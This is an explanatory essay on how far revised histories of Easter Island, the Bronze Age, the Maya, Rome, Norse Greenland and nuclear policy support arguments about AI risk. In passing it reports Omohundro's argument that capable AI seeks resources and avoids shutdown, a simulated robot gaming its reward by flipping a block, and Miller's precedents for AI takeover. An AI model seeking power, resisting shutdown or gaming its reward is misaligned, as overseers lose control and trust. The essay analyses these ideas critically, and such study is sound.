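# How reliable contested historical cases are as evidence in arguments about AI risk

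## What historical evidence do arguments about AI risk use?

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often use history as evidence because nobody has yet observed a machine far more capable than humans. They cite past events that seem similar, such as the spread of printing, the Spanish conquest of the Americas, the building of the atomic bomb and the fall of ancient states. Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution* describes commentators as "feverishly seeking to deploy a diverse array of historical analogies". Historians and archaeologists have changed their accounts of several of these events. Whether those changes matter for AI depends on what each writer used the event to show.

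In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar argue against banning AI development. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. They think countries are unlikely to agree to a moratorium, and that attempting one would itself be a risk because "technologically stagnant societies are historically unstable and prone to collapse".

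That inference holds only if the stagnant societies collapsed, stagnation contributed to their collapse, and inventive societies collapsed less often. A ban on one family of technologies must also count as stagnation, a claim about the present that archaeology cannot settle. The Coming Wave's *Select bibliography* lists two standard works on societal collapse (a rapid, lasting loss of political organization, often with a fall in population, though authors' definitions differ): Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* and Jared Diamond's *Collapse*. Tainter blames falling returns on increasingly complex institutions, and Diamond stresses environmental damage. Neither treats technological stagnation as the main cause. One could argue that invention postpones both problems. Suleyman and Bhaskar hint at this argument when they add that stagnant societies lose the capacity to solve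 problems, but they don't develop it.

### Basic terms

A historical analogy is an inference from one past case to a present one, based on features the two share. For example, in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, James Miller compares humanity's position under a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability, with that of Aboriginal Australians under British colonization.

The alternative is to collect many cases and count how often an outcome occurred. A reference class is a set of past events that a forecaster groups with a new event to estimate its probability, and the base rate is the frequency of an outcome within that class. Suppose a government wants to know whether a ban on some kind of AI system would hold. Its analysts could list every national ban on a technology since 1900 and count how many were still in force after twenty years. The list is the reference class, and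 the share that lasted is the base rate. Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the case at hand. The sentence about stagnant societies is worded like a base rate ("historically", "prone to") but doesn't list or count any cases.

According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, stories convey a risk well but predict badly, because most are too specific to be probable and follow one short chain of causes. Counting past events has an advantage here, but it is hard to find relevant events to count for AI. When Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he knew of no earlier attempt, which he attributed largely to such a system being "in a real sense unprecedented". Forecasters who choose different reference classes can get very different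 estimates from the same history.

### Four jobs for a past case

An existence proof uses a past case only to show that something can happen. A frequency argument counts cases to estimate how often it happens. A mechanism case shows how one thing causes another, and a policy lesson is a recommendation for or against a measure that somebody once tried.

These uses of historical cases differ in how well they hold up when specialists revise their account of whether an event happened, how large it was or what caused it.

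| Job | What must be true of the history | Revision that does most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | The event happened at least once, in roughly the form claimed | Event |
| Frequency | The list includes cases that ended otherwise, and one definition of the outcome applies to all of them | Size, when it moves cases across the line that defines the outcome |
| Mechanism case | The stated cause produced the result | Cause |
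| Policy lesson | The measure made the difference, under conditions that still hold | Cause |

A single historical case can show that something is possible, and later disputes about its details rarely change that. Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos, the laboratory where the United States designed its atomic bomb, which shows that a closely guarded project can leak. This would still be true if historians changed their minds about the spies' motives or about how much time the secrets saved Soviet physicists. But one case does not show whether such leaks are common or extremely rare.

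When an argument relies on a frequency, one mistaken case in a long list barely changes the result. If 10 of 100 states collapsed and one of the ten turns out to have survived, the base rate drops from 10 to 9 percent. But if the list defines a collapse as the loss of more than half the population, and demographers lower all their estimates of the losses, half the collapses could no longer qualify, even though nobody doubts that the events happened. A single mistake also matters more in a short list, since if two of five states collapsed, removing one collapse halves the rate.

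The third use, as evidence of a mechanism, is easy to confuse with an existence proof, because adding a single explanation can turn an existence proof into a mechanism case. "A few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire" is evidence only that such a thing can happen. Adding "because they planned better" makes it a mechanism case, which fails if disease or local allies were the main cause, even if all the dates and battles are correct. Policy lessons can fail in the same way, and they also depend on a judgment about what would have happened without the policy.

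### Counting how often technologies spread

The main argument of *The Coming Wave* rests mostly on how often technologies have spread in the past. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost every foundational technology has followed a "seemingly immutable law" by becoming cheaper and easier to use and then spreading. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, reports that it identifies 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning ones with uses across the whole economy, and treats the present wave of AI and synthetic biology as the twenty-fifth. Suleyman and Bhaskar infer from this record that containing the present wave looks impossible, and they define containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology.

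They then argue that the new wave will be harder to contain than earlier ones because its uses are general, it develops unusually fast, it lets small actors have large effects, and its products increasingly act on their own. Governments and companies also have strategic and commercial reasons to keep developing it whatever the risks. In their view, failure to contain the technology would weaken the nation-state, the institution best placed to contain it, and leave humanity facing either catastrophe from openness or a surveillance regime harsh enough to prevent one. They still end with ten steps toward containment, which they say must be possible even though it does not appear to be. Worley thought that dwelling on past failures, such as the Ottoman attempt to restrict printing, undercut their appeal for containment.

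The record of 24 technologies is weaker evidence than it looks. A technology that a state suppressed early would never have become foundational, so it could not have made the list. This is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they ended in the way one wants to explain, and it distorts both frequencies and causes. A usable base rate would start from technologies that looked feasible and valuable at the outset, including those later abandoned. A reviewer for Raspberry Pi Magazine made a less precise version of this complaint, calling the examples "cherry-picked" and expressing surprise at the claim that nuclear weapons are the only technology anyone has successfully restricted. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) were kinder, calling the story of successive waves boilerplate but counting the long historical frame among the things that set Suleyman's alarm apart from other warnings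 about AI.

The historian Michael Bess reasons in a similar way to Suleyman and Bhaskar. He would welcome an indefinite postponement of machines with human-level general intelligence, but in *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) warns that "the historical track record suggests that we shouldn't bank on it". Like Suleyman and Bhaskar, he doesn't specify which class of historical cases this track record covers.

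On other questions, Suleyman relies less on history or departs from it. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), he recalls that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and that refrigerator makers never intended to damage the ozone layer. He concludes that any technology can go wrong, a claim that needs only examples to support it. On employment, he grants that past automation created new jobs while it destroyed old ones, but asks what happens if AI can do most of the new ones too. It is reasonable to follow precedent on one question and depart from it on another if there is a reason to, and Suleyman gives one. Anyone who thinks containment could go differently this time can also argue for departing from precedent.

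### Showing how things go wrong

Miller, an economist, uses far more historical cases, and his argument depends less on any one of them. His essay, written with extensive help from an AI system, describes thirteen ways superintelligence could end in catastrophe and gives precedents for each. Each section opens with a general claim about AI, often taken from the technical literature, and then presents the historical or biological cases.

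The section on power-seeking, for instance, starts with computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that a capable system with almost any goal will seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, since both make success more likely. It then turns to revolutionaries who promised land reform and found that they first had to secure the army, the police and the newspapers. The section on badly specified goals starts with Goodhart's Law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It then describes Soviet factories that met quotas set in tons by making a few huge, useless nails, and Chinese suppliers who added melamine to watered-down milk because buyers tested for nitrogen as a stand-in for protein.

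These are mechanism cases, so their value as evidence depends on how well their causes are known. Some causes are known very well. Volkswagen's cars passed official emissions tests because its engineers wrote software that recognized the test and switched the engine into a cleaner mode. Other cases are much less certain. Miller's account of fifth-century British rulers who hired Saxon warriors and lost the country to them depends heavily on Gildas, a cleric who wrote well after the events and was denouncing his countrymen's sins. The essay presents both cases in the same confident tone.

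Because the argument relies mainly on theory, removing any one case would weaken it only slightly. Easter Island appears in one sentence, as a "canonical story" of deforestation, in a section on competitive races that also covers doping in sport and the collapse of the cod fisheries. The Spanish conquests matter more. Cortés and Pizarro each get a paragraph near the beginning, and the conclusion returns to the Aztec nobles as people who let a stronger force inside their defenses. (The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has used the same conquests in a separate argument about AI takeover.) Even so, the section on takeover includes more than a dozen other examples, from the Norman conquest of England to the return of OpenAI's chief executive five days after the board dismissed him.

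The essay lists ten cases of hired power turning on the employer, including Rome's Praetorian Guard and the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force that marched on Moscow in 2023. The list cannot show how often this happens, because that would also require counting the many mercenaries who took their pay and went home. In the comments under the essay, Miller agreed that it "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".

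His claims mostly stay within these bounds. He says he wants to answer readers who dismiss such worries as fearmongering, and he calls the examples "rough coordinates on a map of how power behaves". He gives no numerical probability of catastrophe. But he sometimes concludes more than a case supports. For example, he concludes from the food industry's skill at combining sugar, fat and salt that people should assign "a high probability" to AI systems discovering wholly new stimuli that override human judgment. The food industry example shows how this could work, but not how likely AI is to do it.

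### Taking lessons from nuclear history

Research on how to govern AI relies heavily on policy lessons from history, often from the history of nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history, strategy or regulation to AI. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for works in English, then followed up their reference lists. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

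The works reviewed here draw on four areas of history: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. On the early years, Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign for secrecy about nuclear fission and found limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord argued from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI safety work should not wait until just before powerful systems arrive, because rivals would be close behind and leave little time for it. On international security, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each can attack the other's AI infrastructure. On institutions, one objection to proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency is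 that inspectors can find uranium more easily than software, and several authors would control advanced chips instead. The work on domestic rules is the most optimistic. One proposal borrows from nuclear safety the principle that developers must show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold.

Critics often reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons because AI is a general-purpose technology, is largely in private hands, and has had no event like Hiroshima to unite opinion about its danger. Hatz answers that several uses of the analogy do not require close similarity. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, and failed nuclear policies serve as warnings. Governments after 1945 also seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, which makes equally radical proposals for AI easier to discuss. This last use rests on reliable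 evidence, because it requires only that such proposals were seriously considered, and they survive in writing.

Warnings are less reliable than this suggests, because they still depend on getting the cause right. One example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they advise against AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe blame its failure on a combination of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If secrecy was a major cause, a fairer bargain would not have been enough, and the same event would support different advice for AI.

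Hatz reports similar worries from within the literature. Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is hard to learn from a single case whose record may be biased. Hatz adds that AI changes so quickly that the most relevant analogy may change before researchers can study it. Her exclusion rules would also have left out any scholar who examined the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend, so the 43 works in her review lean toward people who found the comparison useful. None of this shows how often lessons drawn from such comparisons turn out to be right.

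### Arguments that need little history

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies very little on past collapses as evidence. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has radically changed human life. In recurrent collapse, world civilization falls and rebuilds in an endless cycle. Bostrom cites Tainter and Diamond on why societies fail, but observes that every historical collapse was local, which matters little for humanity's future as long as other advanced societies survive. A global collapse would need a new kind of threat, such as nuclear war, or a world so interdependent that its societies collapse together.

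An endless cycle would need an even stranger cause, one that struck every advanced civilization and defeated every realistic attempt to counter it, yet never killed everyone. If each round has a probability *p* of ending the cycle, through either the posthuman condition or extinction, the chance that the cycle is still going after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 percent, that is about 8 percent after fifty rounds and 0.6 percent after a hundred. The cycle could last forever only if *p* shrank toward zero quickly enough.

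Bostrom takes the outside view once, when he argues that volcanic eruptions and meteor impacts seem unlikely to wipe humans out soon because humans have survived them for tens of thousands of years. He thinks the worst risks of this century come from technologies that people have yet to build, including superintelligent machines, and the record of surviving natural hazards has no bearing on those. This part of his argument doesn't depend on any of the cases in Tainter and Diamond, so revisions to those cases wouldn't affect it.

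Many arguments for AI risk rest on theory or on experiments with AI models, and do not depend on any story of historical collapse. Omohundro reasons from what almost any goal requires. Other researchers point to what trained systems have already done. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's underside, and it turned the red block upside down. Skeptics can dispute Omohundro's premises, or question whether a quirk in a toy task is good evidence about far more capable systems, but historians' revisions do not affect either dispute.

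## How have famous stories of societal collapse held up?

The most famous example in geographer Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) is the deforestation of Easter Island. Diamond also wrote about the Classic Maya and the Norse settlements in Greenland. These cases are usually discussed alongside two older stories, the end of the Bronze Age in the eastern Mediterranean and the fall of the western Roman Empire.

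Archaeologists and historians have revised all five stories, some of them heavily. Scholars disagree about the events, their size and their causes, and also about what to call them. Two people can agree on everything that happened to the Maya and still disagree about whether to call it a collapse.

### Diamond's account of Easter Island

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, is a volcanic island of about 164 square kilometers in the southeastern Pacific, some 1,900 kilometers from the nearest inhabited land. Polynesians settled it around 1200 and carved hundreds of giant stone statues, the moai, many of which they raised on platforms near the coast. When Dutch ships arrived in 1722, the crews found the statues, a few thousand people and almost no trees.

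Diamond had traced this scene to the loss of a palm forest ten years before his book, in *Easter's End*. In his account, the settlers cut palms to clear gardens, to burn, to build canoes and to move statues, which rival clans made ever larger to outdo each other. Meanwhile the population grew, to 7,000 by a common estimate he quoted, though he thought even 20,000 plausible. The palm died out soon after 1400. Without large trunks nobody could build seagoing canoes, and porpoise bones disappear from the rubbish heaps around 1500. The bare soil dried out and washed away, harvests fell and people went hungry. Once there was no surplus to feed chiefs and priests, warriors took over, and the islanders turned to war and cannibalism. From about 1700 the population crashed to between a quarter and a tenth of its peak.

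Nobody counted the deaths in Easter Island's claimed population crash. Researchers infer it from the gap between eighteenth-century visitors' guesses of 1,500 to 3,000 inhabitants and a much higher earlier peak, which archaeologists estimated from the density of old settlements and the labor the statues seemed to require. If the island never held more than about 3,000 people, there was no crash to explain. Researchers can test the claim by estimating how many people the island could have fed, or by looking for traces of a mass death in the DNA of the survivors' descendants.

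### Looking for the crash

DNA gives the most direct test of whether a population crashed. When a population shrinks sharply, the survivors carry only part of its genetic variety. Their descendants are more closely related to each other, so they share longer stretches of identical DNA, and variants at different places in the genome occur together more often than they would by chance. Geneticists use these patterns to estimate the effective population size in past generations, which is the size of an idealized breeding population that would show the same patterns. A crash should appear as a dip in this estimate, although the estimate does not convert neatly into a head count.

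Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains had reached a Paris museum by 1877 or 1935. All 15 probably lived after the supposed crash but were born before the slave raids and epidemics of the 1860s, which would have made an earlier crash harder to detect. The estimated effective population size is lowest about 28 generations (roughly 800 years) before their births, around the time the island was settled, and rises steadily after that.

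Different histories can produce the same curve, so the team also simulated genomes under many possible histories. Each began with a small founding group and allowed for a later crash, whose date and severity varied. The simulations without a later crash fitted the real genomes best. The team could reject crashes that only 10 to 50 percent of the population survived, a range that easily includes Diamond's figures. They could not reject smaller losses, so the test might well have missed a famine that killed a third of the islanders in 1650.

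The University of Copenhagen's *Easter Island population collapse never happened* (2024) overstates what the simulations show. Its headline is fair about the crash Diamond described, but the simulations don't rule out every decline. Rull (2024), a review by a paleoecologist who has worked on the island's sediments for years, also describes a resilient society but allows for minor declines.

Research on Easter Island's food supply is less conclusive than its publicity suggests. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, where a layer of stones kept the soil moist and slowly released minerals. An earlier team had estimated from satellite images that these gardens covered between 4 and 21 square kilometers, and later researchers used that work to argue that the island could have fed more than 16,000 people. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) mapped the gardens again in *Island-wide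 characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, using shortwave infrared images, in which minerals and damp soil are easier to tell apart. They trained their software on gardens that archaeologists had recorded on foot. The earlier team had mistaken some roads, lava flows and ordinary vegetation for gardens. Davis and colleagues found only 0.76 square kilometers of gardens and put the likely population at about 3,000, close to what European visitors reported.

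That agreement seems to depend on an arithmetic error. An area of 0.76 square kilometers is 76 hectares, close to the roughly 180 acres reported by Binghamton University, where several of the researchers work. But the population calculation multiplies crop yields by 760 hectares. It averages six combinations of soil quality and fallow period to get about 2,000 people, then adds 50% for seafood and other crops. With 76 hectares, the same steps give about 300 people, a tenth of the number the Dutch might have met.

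So either the survey misses most of the gardens or the islanders grew most of their food somewhere else. Smithsonian magazine's *Easter Island did not collapse from overuse of resources after all* reports that Christopher Stevenson, an archaeologist who has studied the gardens, thinks the survey seriously undercounts them. It also reports doubts about whether garden area is a good guide to population. The survey is poor evidence for a population of 3,000, but it does weaken the case for 16,000, because that figure relied on a map that was right only about 60 percent of the time when checked against the ground.

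Radiocarbon dates offer a rougher measure, assuming that more people leave more datable material. In 2020, *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* treated dips in the number of dates as dips in population. It identified declines lasting several generations, called them demographic collapses, and linked them to climate and the loss of palm cover. A year later, *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* argued that a small sample of dates from a steadily growing population would produce the same dips, partly because of irregularities in the curve that converts radiocarbon ages into calendar years. Its models could not determine whether deforestation or climate affected the population, but none of the models that fitted the dates included a crash before Europeans arrived.

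Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who have argued against Diamond's account since the 2000s, worked on the garden survey and the reply on radiocarbon. The geneticists worked separately and used a different kind of evidence, so their result deserves the most weight.

### Palms, rats and drought

Researchers agree that Rapa Nui lost its forest, but they disagree about how much of the loss the islanders caused. Pollen in lake sediments shows that the landscape was full of palms before people came, and the native land birds disappeared along with the forest. Polynesian settlers brought rats, which eat palm nuts. In *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), Hunt and Lipo modeled the rats' population growth and found that it could have reached 11.2 million within 47 years. If the rats ate 95 percent of the seeds, the palms could not have replaced themselves. Hunt and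 Lipo also hold the islanders partly responsible, because they cleared and burned mature trees while the rats ate the seeds.

The ecologists Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork, who documented burned palm stumps on the island, think rats mattered very little compared with people. The model does not resolve this disagreement, because it shows what rats could have done under favorable conditions, and the actual number of rats is unknown. Diamond had already included rats in his 1995 account, noting that they had gnawed every palm nut then known from the island's caves. The newer work shifts some of the blame for the deforestation from people to rats, but does not dispute that the deforestation happened.

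The statues are a weaker part of his explanation. Hunt and Lipo have shown that eighteen people with ropes can "walk" an upright replica of more than four tons by rocking it from side to side, without log rollers or sledges. Ancient carvers may have used another method, and the largest statues weighed far more. But if they walked the statues, competition between clans need not have consumed much of the forest. This weakens Miller's use of the island to illustrate competitive races. The lost forest is good evidence that people can use up something they depend on, but it is much less clear that a contest for status made the islanders do it.

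Diamond's account of the war also has dating problems. He interpreted the island's many obsidian points, called mata'a, as spearheads and daggers used by warriors in the 1600s and 1700s. *Easter Island genocide or ecocide* (2005), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, noted that two of his main sources, Paul Bahn and John Flenley, had dated the spread of these points to the 1700s and 1800s, much of which was after European contact. In 2016 Lipo and colleagues measured more than 400 of the points and found that their shapes varied too much for purpose-made weapons. Islanders probably used them mostly for cutting plants and other everyday work.

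Recent climate research points to drought as a different reason for the islanders' hardship. For *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (2025), Stein, Curtin and colleagues measured hydrogen isotopes in leaf waxes from two wetlands. Plants build these waxes with hydrogen from rainwater, and on Easter Island the rain from large storms contains less of the heavy isotope. Around 1550, waxes from both sites began to contain more of it, which suggests that fewer large storms reached the island. The team estimates that annual rainfall fell by 600 to 800 millimeters and stayed low for more than a century. A recent drought about half as severe dried out one of the island's crater lakes.

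The timing of the drought is more certain than the amount of rainfall, because the researchers converted isotopes into millimeters of rain using modern measurements in which rainfall accounts for only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation. The drought coincides with a slow decline in platform building and the rise of a new cult, in which men won chiefly power through an athletic contest instead of inheriting it. But it is unclear how dry weather might have led to these changes, as the lead author, Redmond Stein, acknowledged in Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025). Stein also didn't dismiss deforestation, and said the research was "not intended to produce a new parable".

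The island's best-documented catastrophe came much later, in the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru kidnapped about a third of the population. International protest forced the return of a few survivors, and a smallpox epidemic followed. About 110 people were left, according to the estimate that Moreno-Mayar and colleagues use. *What really happened on Easter Island?*, Marshall's August 2026 survey of the debate, quotes a ship's surgeon who landed in 1868 and found a nearly empty island with its statues thrown down. Such visitors saw the aftermath of a real collapse and could easily assume that the islanders had caused it.

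### How Diamond's side has replied

Flenley and Bahn, in *Conflicting Views of Easter Island*, defended Diamond's list of causes, which he had taken largely from their books. They separate the underlying causes of a collapse, such as deforestation, from its trigger, such as a small change in climate. The drought would fit as a trigger, though it was not small. But the distinction supports their defense only if there was a collapse, and the genomes are evidence against one on the scale Flenley and Bahn had in mind.

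In 2009 a group of anthropologists and historians published *Questioning Collapse*, a book of essays that criticized Diamond for treating societies as single decision-makers and for overlooking how much of each society survived. They preferred the word "resilience" to "collapse". Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010), a review of the dispute, quotes Diamond's best-known reply, that it makes no sense to call a society "heart-warmingly resilient" when everyone in it ends up dead. This is a fair complaint about the word, and it has some force for the Maya and the Norse. It doesn't help his case on Easter Island before 1722, where the question is whether the mass deaths happened.

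In a critical essay that Discover quotes, Tainter called Diamond "a man with a message". That message about using up resources may be right, but Easter Island is no longer good evidence that doing so kills most of a population.

### The end of the Bronze Age

In the decades around 1200 BC, fire destroyed the palaces of Mycenaean Greece, the Hittite empire in what is now Turkey broke up, and the Syrian trading city of Ugarit fell and never recovered. Egypt survived but soon lost its possessions in Canaan. Older histories often blamed the "Sea Peoples", seaborne raiders and migrants described in Egyptian inscriptions.

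The archaeologist Eric Cline popularized a different explanation in *1177 B.C.* (2014). He argues that drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion, rebellion and the loss of trade struck a group of states that depended on one another, and that trouble in one spread to the rest. In his account, no single disaster would have been enough to cause the collapse. This explanation is relevant to people who worry about global catastrophe because those states resemble the interdependent world in which Bostrom thought a global collapse possible.

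Maps dotted with burned cities helped make the story persuasive. The archaeologist Jesse Millek reviewed the excavation reports behind those dots for *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies at the End of the Bronze Age* (2023). Scholars had listed 153 destructions at 148 sites for this period. Millek concluded that 94 of these destructions, or 61 percent, had been misdated, had been assumed on thin evidence, or had never happened. Such errors spread easily. An excavator mentions some ash in one building, a later author lists the town as destroyed, and the next author copies the list. Some of the genuine destructions affected only part of a town.

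These errors would seriously weaken a frequency argument that counted burned cities, but they do much less to weaken the claim that several states fell. The Hittite empire did not survive, and the Greeks lost the use of writing for about four centuries. Cline's sequel, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), shifts the emphasis to how different societies fared. Assyria and Babylonia survived, while the Phoenicians and Cypriots benefited from the new conditions. These uneven outcomes in an interdependent world complicate any simple lesson about interdependence.

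The evidence for drought, however, has improved. In 2023 Sturt Manning and colleagues published measurements of ancient juniper wood from Gordion, in central Turkey. The tree rings and their carbon isotopes point to exceptionally severe drought in three consecutive years, around 1198 to 1196 BC. A Hittite king could store enough grain for one bad harvest, but three in a row could have emptied the granaries. The dates closely match the empire's last years, but they don't prove that hunger, rather than war or a struggle over the throne, brought it down.

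### The Classic Maya

Between about 760 and 910, kings across the southern Maya lowlands, in today's Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico, stopped putting up dated monuments. The latest known inscription in the Long Count calendar is from 909. Most people eventually left the great southern cities, and forest grew over the ruins.

Diamond blamed the Maya collapse on a combination of overpopulation, deforestation, war, drought and shortsighted kings. The evidence for drought is stronger now than when he wrote. In 1995 David Hodell and colleagues found signs of a dry period in the sediments of a lake in the Yucatán Peninsula, but they could not tell how dry it was. In 2018 Nick Evans, Hodell and others measured water trapped in gypsum crystals from the same lake and estimated that annual rainfall during the dry period was roughly half of today's. In 2025 Daniel James and colleagues used a stalagmite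 from a Yucatán cave to separate wet seasons from dry ones. Between 871 and 1021 they found eight periods of at least three years in which the summer rains that maize farmers depended on failed, including one that lasted 13 years.

Drought alone does not explain well which cities were abandoned and when. War had already emptied the southern city of Dos Pilas by 761, before the worst dry spells in these records. The north of the peninsula is drier than the south, yet the southern cities failed first, while Chichén Itzá in the north grew into a major power during the same dry centuries. Most of the detailed rainfall records also come from the north. The best explanation may be that drought hit kingdoms already weakened by war, whose kings claimed to secure the rain.

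Critics of the word "collapse" emphasize that the Maya never disappeared. New cities rose in the north, the last independent Maya kingdom held out against Spain until 1697, and millions of people speak Mayan languages today. These facts are compatible with a disaster in the south, which may have been larger than Diamond thought. In 2018, Marcello Canuto and colleagues used an airborne laser survey, which can map ruins beneath the trees, to estimate that 7 to 11 million people had lived in the central lowlands at the height of the Classic period. Such estimates depend on guesses about how many houses people occupied at once, as they do on Easter Island. But here the revised peak is higher, which implies that more people later died, moved away or were never born.

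### The western Roman Empire

The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. Historians long treated this as the end of civilization in western Europe, and they have never agreed on why it happened. In 1984 the German historian Alexander Demandt collected 210 causes that earlier writers had proposed.

From the 1970s on, many specialists doubted that "fall" was the right word and argued that the Roman world was transformed more than destroyed. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) described a creative period that lasted from about 200 into the early Islamic centuries, with new forms of religion, art and learning. Walter Goffart argued that Roman authorities had settled many of the incoming peoples through fairly orderly arrangements.

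The archaeologist and historian Bryan Ward-Perkins replied in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) with evidence from ordinary life. Roman peasants had eaten from good, mass-produced pottery and kept their animals under tiled roofs. After the empire broke up, such goods became rare across much of the west. Small coins went out of everyday use in many regions, and even cattle became smaller. Britain suffered worst, and Ward-Perkins thought its economy had fallen below its pre-Roman level.

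Both sides can be right, because theology could flourish while pottery and housing got worse. They do conflict over how violent and damaging the change was, and on that question Ward-Perkins's evidence for a material decline is hard to explain away. In this case later archaeology supports the older story of a fall, though the fall did not happen everywhere at once in 476. The eastern half of the empire prospered well into the sixth century, while parts of the west had been in economic trouble much earlier.

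Even the British case now looks more gradual. In 2025 Christopher Loveluck and colleagues published a study of metal pollution in sediments at Aldborough, a former Roman town in Yorkshire. They found that people there kept producing metal after Roman rule ended, and that output dropped sharply only in the mid-sixth century. Aldborough may not be typical, but it shows that an industry can last more than a century after a government falls.

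### Norse Greenland

Norse settlers from Iceland reached Greenland in the 980s and lived there for over four centuries. They abandoned the smaller Western Settlement around 1350. The last surviving written record of the Eastern Settlement describes a wedding in 1408, and that settlement was empty within a few decades.

Diamond argued that Norse Greenland collapsed because several problems coincided. The Norse damaged their pastures, the climate cooled, trade with Norway dwindled and relations with the Inuit turned hostile. He put much of the blame on the settlers' attachment to European ways. In his account, they kept building churches and raising cattle, ate little fish and never adopted the Inuit harpoons and kayaks that could have helped them hunt enough food to last the winter.

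Later work makes the Greenland Norse look more adaptable. Jette Arneborg and colleagues measured isotopes in Norse skeletons and found that food from the sea, much of it seal, rose from about a fifth of the diet in the early period to as much as four fifths near the end. Diamond had accepted that the Norse hunted seals, so this mainly changes the emphasis of his account. Other researchers now see the colony as partly a business that supplied Europe with walrus ivory. James Barrett and colleagues found in 2020 that hunters had turned to smaller walruses from farther north, a sign that they were running out of animals. European demand may have been weakening at the same time, as elephant ivory became easier to get.

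The climate explanation has changed as well. In 2022, Boyang Zhao and colleagues reported a long drying trend but little sign of cooling at a lake near the Eastern Settlement. Less rain meant less hay, which Norse farmers needed to keep their livestock alive through the winter. Demographers have also lowered the likely peak population from Diamond's figure of about 5,000 to nearer 2,500.

The Greenland settlements still disappeared under all of these revised accounts. Diamond's remark about a society where everyone ends up dead fits Greenland better than the other cases, but even here he may be wrong about the deaths. Archaeologists have found no sign of a final massacre or mass famine at the Eastern Settlement, and many suspect that young people gradually left for Iceland or Norway.

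### Sorting the revisions

The five cases differ in how much of the original story survives.

| Case | Main revision | What stands | Newer evidence for the older story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easter Island | Event: no sign of a crash that killed half the people or more before 1722 | Deforestation; the disaster of the 1860s | A long drought, which suggests hardship but no crash |
| End of the Bronze Age | Size: far fewer burned towns | The fall of the Hittite empire and the Mycenaean palaces | Three years of severe drought around 1198 to 1196 BC |
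| Classic Maya | Cause and label: drought matters more, but Maya society continued | The abandonment of the southern cities | Precise drought records; higher estimates of peak population |
| Western Roman Empire | Label: "transformation" against "fall" | The end of the western state | The decline of pottery, housing and coinage |
| Norse Greenland | Cause: less stubbornness, more trade and drought | The end of both settlements | Signs of environmental stress, though from dryness more than cold |

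Easter Island is the only one of the five cases in which the collapse itself has not held up. In the other four, a state or settlement did collapse, by almost any definition. Archaeologists have therefore not debunked collapse in general, and several cases still show that complex societies can fall apart.

Claims about what caused the collapses have held up less well. For each of the four surviving collapses, specialists still disagree about how much weight to give drought, war, trade and politics. Better climate records have given researchers a clearer view of past droughts, but they also create a bias. Lake beds and stalagmites can preserve evidence of a drought for thousands of years, while a quarrel over a throne may leave no trace. Researchers will keep finding droughts near collapses partly because evidence of drought is more likely to survive. To show that drought causes collapse,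 they would also have to count the severe droughts that societies survived, as Easter Island appears to have done after 1550.

These cases give little support to Suleyman and Bhaskar's claim that stagnant societies tend to collapse. Greenland fits the claim best, because Diamond's Norse had better tools available and did not adopt them, but later work on diet and trade has weakened that part of his account most. The Bronze Age kingdoms, the Maya cities and the Roman Empire all fell even though they were among the most technically accomplished societies of their time and region.

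## Can records of fallen states give a base rate for catastrophe?

Several researchers have compiled long lists of fallen states to find out how long states usually last, rather than relying on single stories such as those of Easter Island or the Maya. These lists can be used to calculate the chance that a state will end within a given period. That figure could be used as an estimate of the chance that present civilization will fall, but it depends heavily on what the researcher counts as a state and as an ending, and it is not a probability of human extinction.

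### From a list to a probability

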